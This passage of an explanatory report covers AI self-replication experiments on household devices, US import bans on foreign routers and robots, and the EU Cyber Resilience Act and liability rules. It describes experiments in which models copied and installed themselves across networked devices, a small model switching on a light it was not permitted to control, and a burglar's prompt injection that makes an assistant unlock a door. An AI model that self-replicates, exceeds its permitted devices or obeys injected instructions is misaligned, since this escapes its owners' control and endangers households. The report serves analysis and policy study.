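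The researchers had made the network easy to attack by giving every machine a known weakness and putting no internal barriers between machines. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and expect even basic barriers to limit the worm considerably. They gave the worm no means of hiding and have not released it. The worm took about five days to reach half of the machines because the model had to reason at length about each target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which includes an outside review of the experiment, describes it as good evidence that a worm can adapt, but weaker evidence that one could spread unnoticed.

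On 12 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of whether such a worm could work without GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded from several separate experiments that small models might be able to copy themselves across household devices within months.

In one of them, they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. No single box had enough memory for the model's 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds, so each box held part of the model. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 100-word answer takes five or six minutes, and a task that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about seven hours.

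Another experiment tested whether a model could set up a second model on unfamiliar hardware, a task that often goes wrong even for human programmers. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. The nine included a powerful gaming graphics card, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, so the result is not limited to cheap household products.

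The researchers then tested the whole process on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Starting from one of them, an AI system had to find the others, copy a model to each and get it running. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

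Zhou and Freeman describe these results as an upper bound on what the models could do in practice. They had left the imitation devices' testing interface open, with no login, so the models did not have to break in. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions the missing security steps.

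### What the sceptics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment had been "engineered to succeed" and still did not support Anthropic's headline claim. He complained that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the researchers instructed the programs to spread, and that the target machines needed no password.

The missing password is less of a problem for TV boxes than for other devices, because Brundage found the same opening on virtually every box he tested. The experiment was also easier than real life because all eight machines shared a network, while most TV boxes sit in separate homes behind separate routers. Kimwolf needed a flaw in a proxy service to get from one home to another, and IPIDEA has since fixed it.

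The instruction to spread matters a great deal if the worry is that an AI system might decide to copy itself, but much less if the worry is criminals, who would give the same instruction.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a further objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 planned the work, but it copied a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, to the devices. A self-copying program has to copy whatever does the planning, so this was not self-replication in the strict sense. The TV boxes ran a fairly capable model, but people had installed it. No experiment has yet shown a model on cheap boxes finding more boxes and installing itself on them.

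Zhou and Freeman expect models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. In a different study of self-replication, covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate of Anthropic's most advanced models rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months. Small models may not improve as quickly as these larger ones, but repeating the test on the eight imitation devices with the newest small models would soon show whether the forecast was right.

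The small memory of a cheap device would still be a constraint. Saxton ran Google's Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, on a small computer with 4GB of memory, the same amount as each of Anthropic's TV boxes. It produced about 13 tokens per second, more than 30 times as fast as the larger model on 15 boxes, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of three permitted devices. A version with four billion parameters would not fit in memory alongside the computer's normal work. Whoever built a worm for such hardware would have to choose between a fast model that makes basic mistakes and a better one that needs many boxes and runs very slowly. Splitting a model between boxes in different homes would probably be even slower than on Anthropic's 15, which shared one local network.

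Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, a worm would take about nine weeks to spread from one device to two million. Mirai at first doubled every 75 minutes, and Kimwolf once recovered to two million devices in a couple of days. A criminal who wants to rent out TV boxes has no reason to replace a fast, simple method with a slow one.

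The authorities disrupted Kimwolf by seizing the servers that gave it orders. An AI worm that planned for itself would not need such servers. But an operator who used the worm to sell proxy connections would still need servers to direct customers' traffic to the infected boxes, and the police could look for those. The worm would be hardest to stop if its creator wanted only to cause damage, or if nobody controlled it.

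The defences would be familiar. The outside review of the Toronto worm lists patching, separating parts of a network, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines. Nobody can patch a TV box whose maker sends no updates, but its owner can unplug it or put it on the router's guest network, which usually keeps it away from the household's other devices. Synthient has a web page where people can check whether their internet address has appeared among Kimwolf's, but they will look for it only if they already suspect the box.

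## American import bans on foreign-made routers and robots

The US government can keep a product from reaching shops. Most electronic devices need an authorisation from the FCC before anyone may import, market or sell them (FCC, 2026), and equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get one. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the FCC added four types of foreign-made product to the list: drones, home routers, power inverters and mobile robots (including robot vacuum cleaners).

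### From named companies to whole product types

The FCC maintains the Covered List under a 2019 law. It can add equipment only after national security agencies determine that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and it must add the equipment once they do. The first entries, from March 2021, named companies, including Huawei, ZTE and Dahua.

On 22 December 2025, the FCC added drones and their critical components "produced in a foreign country" to its Covered List, regardless of manufacturer. The agencies had cited the crowds expected at events such as the 2026 football World Cup, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*. The government later exempted toy drones and, until January 2028, drones that meet a "Buy American" standard or appear on a list of models cleared for military use.

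### The router ban of March 2026

Home routers followed on 23 March 2026. The FCC (2026) published the agencies' full determination, which is based on two risks. One is dependence on foreign suppliers for a product that the economy, infrastructure and defence need. The other is that attackers could use compromised routers to monitor network traffic, steal data, build botnets or reach critical infrastructure. As evidence, the agencies cited Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, three hacking campaigns against American communications, energy, transport and water systems. US investigators blamed the campaigns on people working within or for the Chinese government, according to Quartz's *FCC bans foreign-made router imports*.

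The ban covers routers meant mainly for homes that customers can install themselves. It does not cover routers intended only for businesses, industry or the military, according to Mondaq's *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer-Grade Routers Added to Covered List*.

"Production" includes any major stage of making the router, such as manufacturing, assembly, design or development. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* explains that an American company that designs a router at home and builds it abroad needs an exemption, as does a foreign company that designs one abroad and builds it in the United States. Factories outside the United States, mostly in Taiwan and China, make almost all consumer routers, so the ban covered nearly every future model.

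A maker can ask the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which lasts up to 18 months. The application has to list:

- the company's owners, directors and any foreign government influence
- every component and its country of origin
- who owns the design and who is responsible for software updates
- a dated plan for moving production to the United States, with progress reports every quarter

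The Finnish company Nokia obtained approval until 31 October 2027 for one new router, according to Converge Digest's *FCC Exempts Nokia Wi-Fi 8 Router, Elevon UAS*.

Households may keep the routers they own, and shops may continue to import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised. The FCC has given itself the power to end such sales. In July 2026 it proposed to use that power against "military-grade" drones, but it has not done so for routers.

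### How the ban nearly stopped security updates

Under a rule that took effect in December 2025, makers may not change equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorised it earlier. The rule covered software as well as hardware, so a maker that found a serious flaw in a router already in people's homes would have been forbidden to repair it.

The FCC therefore issued a waiver on the day it listed routers, lasting until at least 1 March 2027, less than a year later. The waiver allowed updates that reduce harm to consumers, such as those that fix security flaws or keep a router working with new operating systems. Industry groups objected, and in May the FCC moved the date to 1 January 2029, citing mainly the danger of unsupported hardware, according to CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026).

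The FCC may well extend the waiver again, but makers cannot count on that when they plan their budgets. If it lapses, a household that legally bought an older model in December 2028 could lose security updates within weeks. Makers will also find it harder to promise five years of updates when the law guarantees them permission to provide updates for less than three.

Hardware changes still require a separate waiver. In May 2026, the FCC (2026) allowed AT&T's suppliers to make two types of hardware change to routers for one year, so that AT&T's customers would not risk losing broadband. Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year* reports that members of the cable industry's trade association got a similar waiver.

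### Which household robots the July ban covers

On 28 July 2026, the FCC listed "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels or batteries into the kind that household appliances use. The announcement emphasised humanoid and four-legged robots. Schenck (2026) reported in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners* that the FCC soon confirmed robot vacuum cleaners were included.

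The legal definition is broad. It covers a machine that moves along the ground at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, which is very slow by modern standards, and software that controls functions such as navigation. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out these conditions and the exclusions, which apply to new foreign-produced models as follows.

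| Household product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner or mop | Yes, if over 4.4 pounds with its dock | Meets the definition |
| Robot lawn mower | Yes, if over 4.4 pounds with its dock | Meets the definition |
| Humanoid or robot dog | Yes, if over 4.4 pounds with its dock | Meets the definition |
| Robot pool cleaner | No | Excluded as an underwater vehicle |
| Powered wheelchair | No | Excluded as a medical device |
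| Toy robot of 4.4 pounds or less | No | Too light |
| Smart speaker, oven or washing machine | No | Does not move around |

The five biggest makers of robot vacuums are all Chinese, according to Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower*. As with routers, owners can keep their machines and shops can sell models that the FCC had already authorised. Makers can send those models software updates until at least January 2029.

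"Foreign-produced" has a different meaning for robots than for routers. A robot is exempt from the ban if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that foreign design no longer disqualifies a product. A company could therefore design a robot vacuum in China, run Chinese software on it and sell it in the United States, provided it builds the vacuum there and meets the component threshold. A robot that fails the test needs a conditional approval from the Department of War, and makers must apply by 1 January 2028.

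The FCC granted the first waiver for robots in October 2026, for industrial rather than household machines. *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026) reports that Intel had told the FCC its factory machines might not receive equipment updates, which could hinder its chip production. According to EconoTimes (2026), Intel received one year to keep using, servicing and modifying specified driverless vehicles that carry materials around its American chip plants. The waiver did not allow any new models into the country. *Covered List Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley, describes it as the first permission to change the hardware of a robot authorised before the ban.

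### Whether the place of production predicts security

The agencies wrote that routers produced abroad were "directly implicated" in the three Typhoon campaigns, but they did not name the makers. Other official accounts named American companies. In January 2024, when the Justice Department broke up a botnet that Volt Typhoon used, it said the vast majority of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates. The government's advisory on Salt Typhoon, which the determination cites, lists flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The Salt Typhoon attackers concentrated on the large routers of telecommunications companies, which a ban on home routers does not cover.

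Another cited case fits the government's argument better. In October 2024, Microsoft described attackers who used a network of hijacked home routers to guess passwords. Most of the routers were made by TP-Link, a company founded in China. But the attackers hijacked them through a vulnerability, and the determination contains no evidence that TP-Link put it there on purpose.

The claim about "routers produced abroad" may still be literally true of all these cases, since American brands also build their routers in other countries. But this makes it weak evidence that foreign production reduces security. Suppose 99% of the home routers in use were made abroad and attackers hijack 1% of routers, wherever they were made. Out of ten million routers, they would hijack 99,000 foreign-made ones and 1,000 American-made ones. Foreign-made routers would account for 99% of the hijacked devices even though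 origin had no effect on security. To show an effect, the agencies would have needed to compare hijacking rates for foreign-made and American-made routers of similar age and price. The determination contains no such comparison, and one would be hard to produce with so few American-made routers on sale.

Mirai does not suggest a strong link between security and a maker's nationality either. Besides Chinese companies, the makers with the most identified devices included Cisco, Taiwan's ZyXEL and Latvia's MikroTik. The Mirai devices and the Volt Typhoon routers either had a default password or lacked updates.

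Origin matters more for deliberate sabotage. A government can order a company within its borders to add a backdoor or send a malicious update, and a security test before sale might find neither. For robots, the agencies could cite a possible pre-installed backdoor in a four-legged model, along with flaws that exposed camera feeds and maps from thousands of homes. BADBOX 2.0 is also evidence that factories matter, because some of its devices left Chinese factories with malware installed. However, TV boxes are not a product type on the Covered List.

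If the worry is sabotage by the Chinese government, a ban on all foreign production is too broad, since it treats a router from Taiwan or Finland like one from China. The Commerce Department's earlier restrictions on connected cars are narrower and apply only to technology linked to China or Russia. The FCC's July listing has no such limit, although UC Today's *US Targets Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Hacking Fears* says China's robotics industry is its clear target.

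Under a separate, more precise rule, in force since 13 October 2026, the FCC refuses to authorise certain devices whose logic-bearing components, such as processors, come from companies named on the Covered List. It soon barred two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei. Checks on components could uncover a supplier hidden behind other companies' brands, as XiongMai was, but XiongMai is not on the list.

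### The supply argument and what the ban costs

Besides citing the risk of hacking, the agencies argue that the United States should not rely on other countries for equipment it needs every day. A foreign government could stop exports in a crisis, leaving American households unable to buy even perfectly secure routers. This concern applies to any product made abroad, which explains why the ban includes allies and why applicants must submit a plan for American factories.

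The argument is stronger for routers than for vacuum cleaners, which a household can do without. The agencies are also thinking ahead about humanoids, since they consider robotics critical to defence and to rebuilding American industry. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, an American trade group, welcomed the robot ban as necessary. Others suspect "market protectionism", according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*.

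Buyers will probably bear part of the cost of these bans through higher prices. If production were already cheaper in the United States, makers would have moved there without a ban, and keeping out rivals weakens the pressure to hold prices down. Prices may not jump immediately, because older models remain on sale. But the drone ban suggests that trade can shrink quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% from a year earlier after the listing of the Chinese maker DJI.

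Higher prices could also make home networks less secure. A family that would have replaced a ten-year-old router for $60 may keep it for longer if a new one costs $90, and the Volt Typhoon botnet was made up of old routers that no longer received updates. Families that do buy may get an ageing design, because a maker can keep selling its 2025 model but cannot launch a better one without approval. These drawbacks might be acceptable if the new American routers were much safer, but the ban does not require them to be. A company could build a router entirely in the United States, give every unit the same password and never send an update, without breaking the Covered List rules.

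The agencies took their definition of a router from NIST's 2024 *Recommended Cybersecurity Requirements for Consumer-Grade Router Products* and quoted its warning about compromised routers, but did not make its recommendations compulsory. Under the guidance for conditional approvals, applicants do not have to provide information about passwords, the support period or the results of security tests, though officials may request more information. Singapore's compulsory label for home routers sets security requirements regardless of where the router was made, while the American Cyber Trust Mark is voluntary.

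### A ban that does not depend on what a robot does

The July listing appears to be the first American rule written specifically to decide which household robots companies may sell, though general product-safety law already applied to them. AI matters only in helping to decide whether a product counts as a robot, since the definition covers control software that can include the weights, or parameters, of an AI model. After that, Sidley writes, coverage "turns entirely on hardware provenance".

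Two humanoids with identical software could therefore be treated differently. Suppose that both can open the front door, pick up a kitchen knife and carry out a long list of chores without asking anyone. The one built in a foreign factory needs an exemption, while the one built in an American factory from mostly American parts needs only the ordinary FCC authorisation. The American maker does not have to show how the robot responds to a stranger's commands or whether its owner can stop it. The rules also make no allowance for a foreign robot that asks permission before every action.

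The FCC could not easily fill this gap through the Covered List, because the commission may add only what the security agencies tell it to. The FCC has proposed that makers of listed product types disclose each device's hardware and software components. K&L Gates reports that the same proposal would cut the number of foreign-made robots a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40, leaving American laboratories far fewer to test.

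## The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and product liability rules

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected products from every country, whereas the American import bans depend on where a company builds its routers and robots. From 11 December 2027, new connected products sold in the EU must meet these requirements, and their makers must then keep fixing security flaws for years. A new product liability directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers compensation for people hurt by faulty products. It treats software as a product, so a company may have to pay for harm that its assistant causes.

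### Security before and after the sale

The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, even indirectly. A few kinds of product, such as cars and medical devices, have their own rules. The maker starts with a written risk assessment, which considers how, where and for how long people will use the product. It must then build in 13 security properties wherever they are relevant to those risks. Among other things, the product must:

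- have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale
- come with secure default settings
- install security updates automatically, unless the owner opts out
- keep out unauthorised users
- protect data and commands from tampering
- leave attackers as few ways in as possible
- do as little harm as possible to other devices and networks

A maker may leave out a property that doesn't apply to its product, but it must justify the omission in a technical file that officials can demand to see.

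The requirement to limit harm to other networks addresses the damage to strangers that Schneier described. Makers otherwise have little commercial reason to prevent that damage.

After the sale, the maker must test its products regularly, fix flaws without delay and send free security updates. It must also keep a list of the main software components in each product. If a component has a flaw, the maker must fix it and tell whoever maintains the component. So a brand that bought XiongMai's circuit boards could not excuse a flaw by saying that somebody else wrote the software. A company still using the abandoned web server program Boa would have to repair or replace it.

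### Five years of updates, with an exception

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to repair flaws and sets a minimum support period, neither of which is among Britain's three duties. The support period must reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product. It must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, in which case support must cover that life. On a plain reading, the maker of a refrigerator that lasts 25 years must support it for much longer than five.

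Makers will probably resist that reading. The Act lets them consider their rivals' support periods, so if every maker in an industry offers five years, they could all continue to do so. The exception also gives the maker of a cheap camera a reason to call it short-lived. But makers must record how they chose the period, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can set a minimum for a type of product if market data suggest that support periods are too short.

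Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Both camera makers in the earlier example would now have to send updates. The careful maker would no longer lose customers to a cheaper rival, and buyers of either camera would probably pay about $3 more.

### Reporting within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" flaws, meaning those that attackers are known to have used. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

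Makers submit these reports through a single online platform, which was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The platform passes the reports to ENISA and to the national teams that respond to security incidents. Makers must also warn affected users. If they don't do so in time, a national team can warn the users instead.

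The Mirai attacks would have triggered this duty, but SEC Consult's private warnings to XiongMai would not have done so on their own, because a flaw that nobody has exploited does not have to be reported. Anyone other than the maker may also notify a national team, which must then inform the maker, so a maker that never looks for attacks may still learn of one it has to report.

Makers must report exploited flaws even in products already in people's homes. However, the Commission's guidance of July 2026 exempts exploitation that a maker knew about before 11 September (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Until December 2027, the Act does not require makers to fix the flaws they report.

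### The timetable, and the radio rules already in force

The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act, but the main dates of the Cyber Resilience Act remain as they were in 2024.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Security rules for internet-connected radio equipment |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for approving the bodies that will assess products under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
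| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws on product liability |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses |
| 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The radio rules already cover most new household devices, because most connect by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Internet-connected equipment must not harm networks or misuse their resources, as a camera in a botnet does. Equipment that handles personal data must protect it, and equipment that can transfer money must have safeguards against fraud. The last requirement could apply to a speaker that pays for its owner's orders. But the rules set no minimum support period.

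Products sold before 11 December 2027 do not have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements unless they later undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects the product's compliance or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. If a company sells a speaker in 2026 that answers questions and plays music, and a 2028 update lets it unlock doors and spend money, the update probably changes the speaker's purpose, which would bring it under the full Act. Singapore's labels have no such provision for assistants that gain abilities after they are sold.

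### Which products face a stricter assessment

Before selling a product, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements. For most products, the maker does this alone, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, the EU's general mark of compliance. The Act sets stricter rules for listed "important" products, several of which are household devices.

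| Household product | On the "important" list? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart home virtual assistant | Yes | The maker, if it fully follows an official standard; otherwise an outside body |
| Smart lock, security camera, baby monitor or alarm | Yes | Same |
| Connected toy that talks, films or tracks location | Yes | Same |
| Home router | Yes | Same |
| Washing machine or oven with a built-in assistant | No | The maker |
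| Robot vacuum cleaner or home humanoid | Not as such | The maker |

An outside body can examine the product's design documents and a sample, run tests and issue a certificate, or it can approve the maker's whole quality system. Either check is more thorough than the maker's own declaration that the product complies. But a maker of locks or assistants can avoid the outside check by following a standard that the EU has officially recognised for the purpose, so much of the protection will depend on what those standards contain.

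Whether a product is on the list depends on its core function, so building an assistant into an oven does not in itself make the oven an important product. A humanoid that can open the front door and use a knife would also avoid the stricter assessment, unless officials decided its core function was already on the list. The Commission can add categories, so it could close this gap without a new law.

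Standards bodies are still writing most of the standards. The first, on general security principles, appeared on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. ETSI published 17 final drafts in August, including ones for smart home appliances, home security systems and toys. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, expected final versions by December. If a product's standard is late, every maker of that product will need an outside body to assess it, and there may not be enough of these bodies. The Act asks member countries to try to have enough by 11 December 2026.

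The assessment also includes online services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the maker developed them or had them developed. A company that runs its own assistant for its own speaker must therefore assess both. The maker of a washing machine that accepts commands from another company's assistant does not have to assess that assistant, because it did not design it. The American Cyber Trust Mark makes a similar distinction.

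### Prompt injection and honest mistakes

The Act's requirements don't name prompt injection, but their general wording covers it fairly well. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and an assistant that obeys a stranger's message has one. The product must also protect commands against manipulation the user has not authorised. If a maker learned that burglars were using such messages to open doors, it would have to report this within 24 hours.

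Applying the ban on "known exploitable vulnerabilities" will be harder. If a maker knows that hostile messages fool its assistant once in a thousand attempts, a strict reading would keep the assistant off the market. Officials might instead accept that the flaw is no longer exploitable in practice if the assistant cannot open a door without a code. This reading seems more likely, since the requirements depend on a risk assessment, but no regulator or court has yet had to choose between the two.

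ETSI's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (July 2026) has no requirement with prompt injection in its title, but several of its requirements could help protect against it. These include authentication for "functions whose use can cause harm", permissions limited to what is necessary, checks on incoming data, and logs of what the assistant has done.

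Checks on incoming data work well when the data have a fixed form. Software can reject a date with 40 days in the month, but a malicious instruction may look like any other sentence. Authentication is more promising if it happens at the right moment. A lock that requires a code each time it opens would block such an instruction. But if the owner logs in once and the assistant then acts with the owner's permissions all day, a malicious command will pass the same check as a legitimate one.

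EN 304 223, the European standard that grew out of Britain's AI code, does cover indirect prompt injection, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. But it is not one of the 17 drafts, so following it would not by itself let an assistant's maker avoid an outside assessment.

The Cyber Resilience Act helps much less when an assistant makes a mistake and no one has attacked it. If an assistant mishears its owner and turns on an oven, its security has not failed. The EU's general product safety rules can apply to the resulting fire risk, because they cover dangers that the Act leaves out. If the assistant books an expensive and unsuitable plumber, neither law is likely to help, and the owner would have to rely on consumer and contract law.

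### Where the AI Act applies

The AI Act's heaviest duties, which include risk management and human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of eight listed areas, such as hiring, education or policing. The list does not cover a household device that buys detergent or unlocks a door for the family, but it could cover a toy or speaker that tries to detect its user's emotions.

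A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws. Most household goods probably don't qualify, since their makers can usually do the assessment themselves if they follow official standards. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), a 2026 amendment delayed the duties for the eight areas until 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time.

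Other parts of the AI Act already apply to household products. Since 2 August 2026, an assistant's provider has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit children's age to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, which could matter for toys. Neither rule requires an ordinary assistant to ask before it acts.

### When an assistant opens the door

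The EU has had product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The 1985 rules did not make clear whether software counted as a product. Directive 2024/2853 settles this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law covers apps and AI systems and allows claims for lost data.

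Suppose a family buys a smart speaker in 2028 and connects it to the front-door lock. A burglar sends the family a message containing a hidden instruction to unlock the door. The speaker's assistant follows the instruction while summarising the day's messages. The burglar injures a resident, smashes a television and leaves with a laptop.

The burglar is liable, but the police may never find him. The resident can claim against the speaker's maker under the new directive, but has to show that the speaker was defective and that the defect caused the resident damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider how the speaker works with other devices, including the lock, and whether it met the relevant security requirements.

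A resident would find it very difficult to prove a defect inside a language model, but the directive makes this easier. Once the resident has presented a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the assistant's logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the speaker was defective. It also presumes a defect if the speaker did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could decide the case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the resident only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

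The maker could not reduce its liability by blaming the burglar who sent the message. It might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the speaker, a defence many countries allow, but that would be difficult because prompt injection is well known. If the owner had switched off a code that the lock normally requires, the court could reduce the compensation.

The lock's maker may also be liable. It would argue that the lock worked as designed when it opened on a valid command. The resident would reply that a front-door lock should not open on an assistant's command alone. If the court found both products defective, the resident could claim the full amount from either company, and the companies would have to divide the cost between themselves.

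| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The resident's injury | Yes |
| The smashed television | Yes |
| Family photos that the burglar deletes | Yes |
| The stolen laptop | Unclear, because the directive refers to damaged or destroyed property |
| Money that the assistant transfers to a criminal | No |

The last row matters most for assistants that shop. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. The paper contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. An owner whose assistant buys 200 bottles of detergent would need another legal basis for a claim.

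A fine under the Cyber Resilience Act would go to the state, not to the resident. If the family had bought a speaker that went on the market in January 2027, the new liability rules would apply but the Act's security requirements would not, so the resident could not use a breach of those requirements to show that the speaker was defective.

The directive also depends on national law. As of 4 December 2026, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrian victims may have to use the old law for a while. Januschewsky also notes that a maker can be liable for failing to provide security updates while it still controls the software, which gives makers a financial reason to keep providing them.

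Badiei and colleagues opposed this kind of strict liability because they expected it to discourage new products. It will make insurers and manufacturers think harder about connecting assistants to locks. But it does little about botnets, because a website owner whose site is taken offline by a DDoS attack mainly loses income, which the directive doesn't cover. The EU relies on the Cyber Resilience Act to prevent that kind of damage.

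### Open-source developers and small firms

Many connected products contain open-source software, which anybody may use and change without paying. Volunteers who write this software feared they would have the same duties as a camera company. The final Act exempts free software that its makers do not try to earn money from, and people who contribute to open-source projects they are not responsible for. Foundations that support software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and cannot be fined.

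It can still be unclear whether a developer counts as commercial. A developer who accepts donations well above the project's costs may, depending on whether the aim is to make a profit. Companies that use volunteers' code may also ask the volunteers for paperwork, although the Act makes the companies responsible for checking the code.

Small firms have a stronger complaint about the Act. In *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the blogger Michael Tsai quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy". Elemans objects that app developers must provide free updates for five years without changing the app's operating system requirements, and that the five years start again with each purchase. The Act does allow developers to fix only the latest version of an app, provided existing users can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for new equipment or software.

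Small firms can also use simplified paperwork, pay lower assessment fees and avoid fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Commission has published guidance for businesses of all sizes, described in its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

None of this removes the cost of writing updates. The updates that cost $3 per camera in the earlier example would cost $30 per camera for a firm that sells 10,000 cameras instead of 100,000. The firm could share the cost by building on software that another company maintains, but some small makers will probably leave the market. Society would lose little if that removed insecure cameras that were cheap only because other people bore the damage, but some useful niche devices might disappear too.

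### Importers, online sellers and direct imports

An importer must check that the maker has assessed the product, prepared the technical file and attached the CE marking. It must also put its name and contact details on the product, its packaging or its documents. Shops, including online ones, must check the marking, the maker's details and the end date of support. If they have reason to believe a product breaks the rules, they must stop selling it. A company that sells somebody else's product under its own brand takes on all the maker's duties.

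The maximum fine for breaking the security or reporting requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for importers and shops that fail in their own duties, and €5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. Consumer groups can also bring collective actions, whereas owners cannot sue under California's law.

These duties work best when somebody in the EU handles the product. The Act defines an importer as a person or company established in the EU, so there may be no importer when a shopper orders an unbranded TV box directly from a seller in China. A marketplace that only lists the box may not count as a distributor either. The maker is still breaking the law if the box is insecure, but national authorities would have the same trouble as Britain's regulator in collecting a fine. The CE marking would not help the shopper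 much, because makers of ordinary products attach it themselves.

The liability directive narrows this gap by letting victims claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU when the maker is outside it. If there is neither, they can claim from a company that stores and ships the product from within the EU or, in some circumstances, from the online marketplace. This would give warehouse companies with European assets a reason to check the products they ship. Victims could still have no one in the EU to claim from if the product was posted directly from abroad.

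The authorities can order products off the market and must carry out coordinated "sweeps" of particular product types, in which inspectors may pose as customers. Inspectors who bought a few dozen TV boxes this way could soon find an open testing mode like the one Brundage found. But the authorities cannot enforce the main security requirements before December 2027, and the British experience suggests that results will depend heavily on whether they then impose fines. The Commission's first full review of the Act is due by 11 December 2030.

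## Alexa, Gemini and the commercial case for assistants that act

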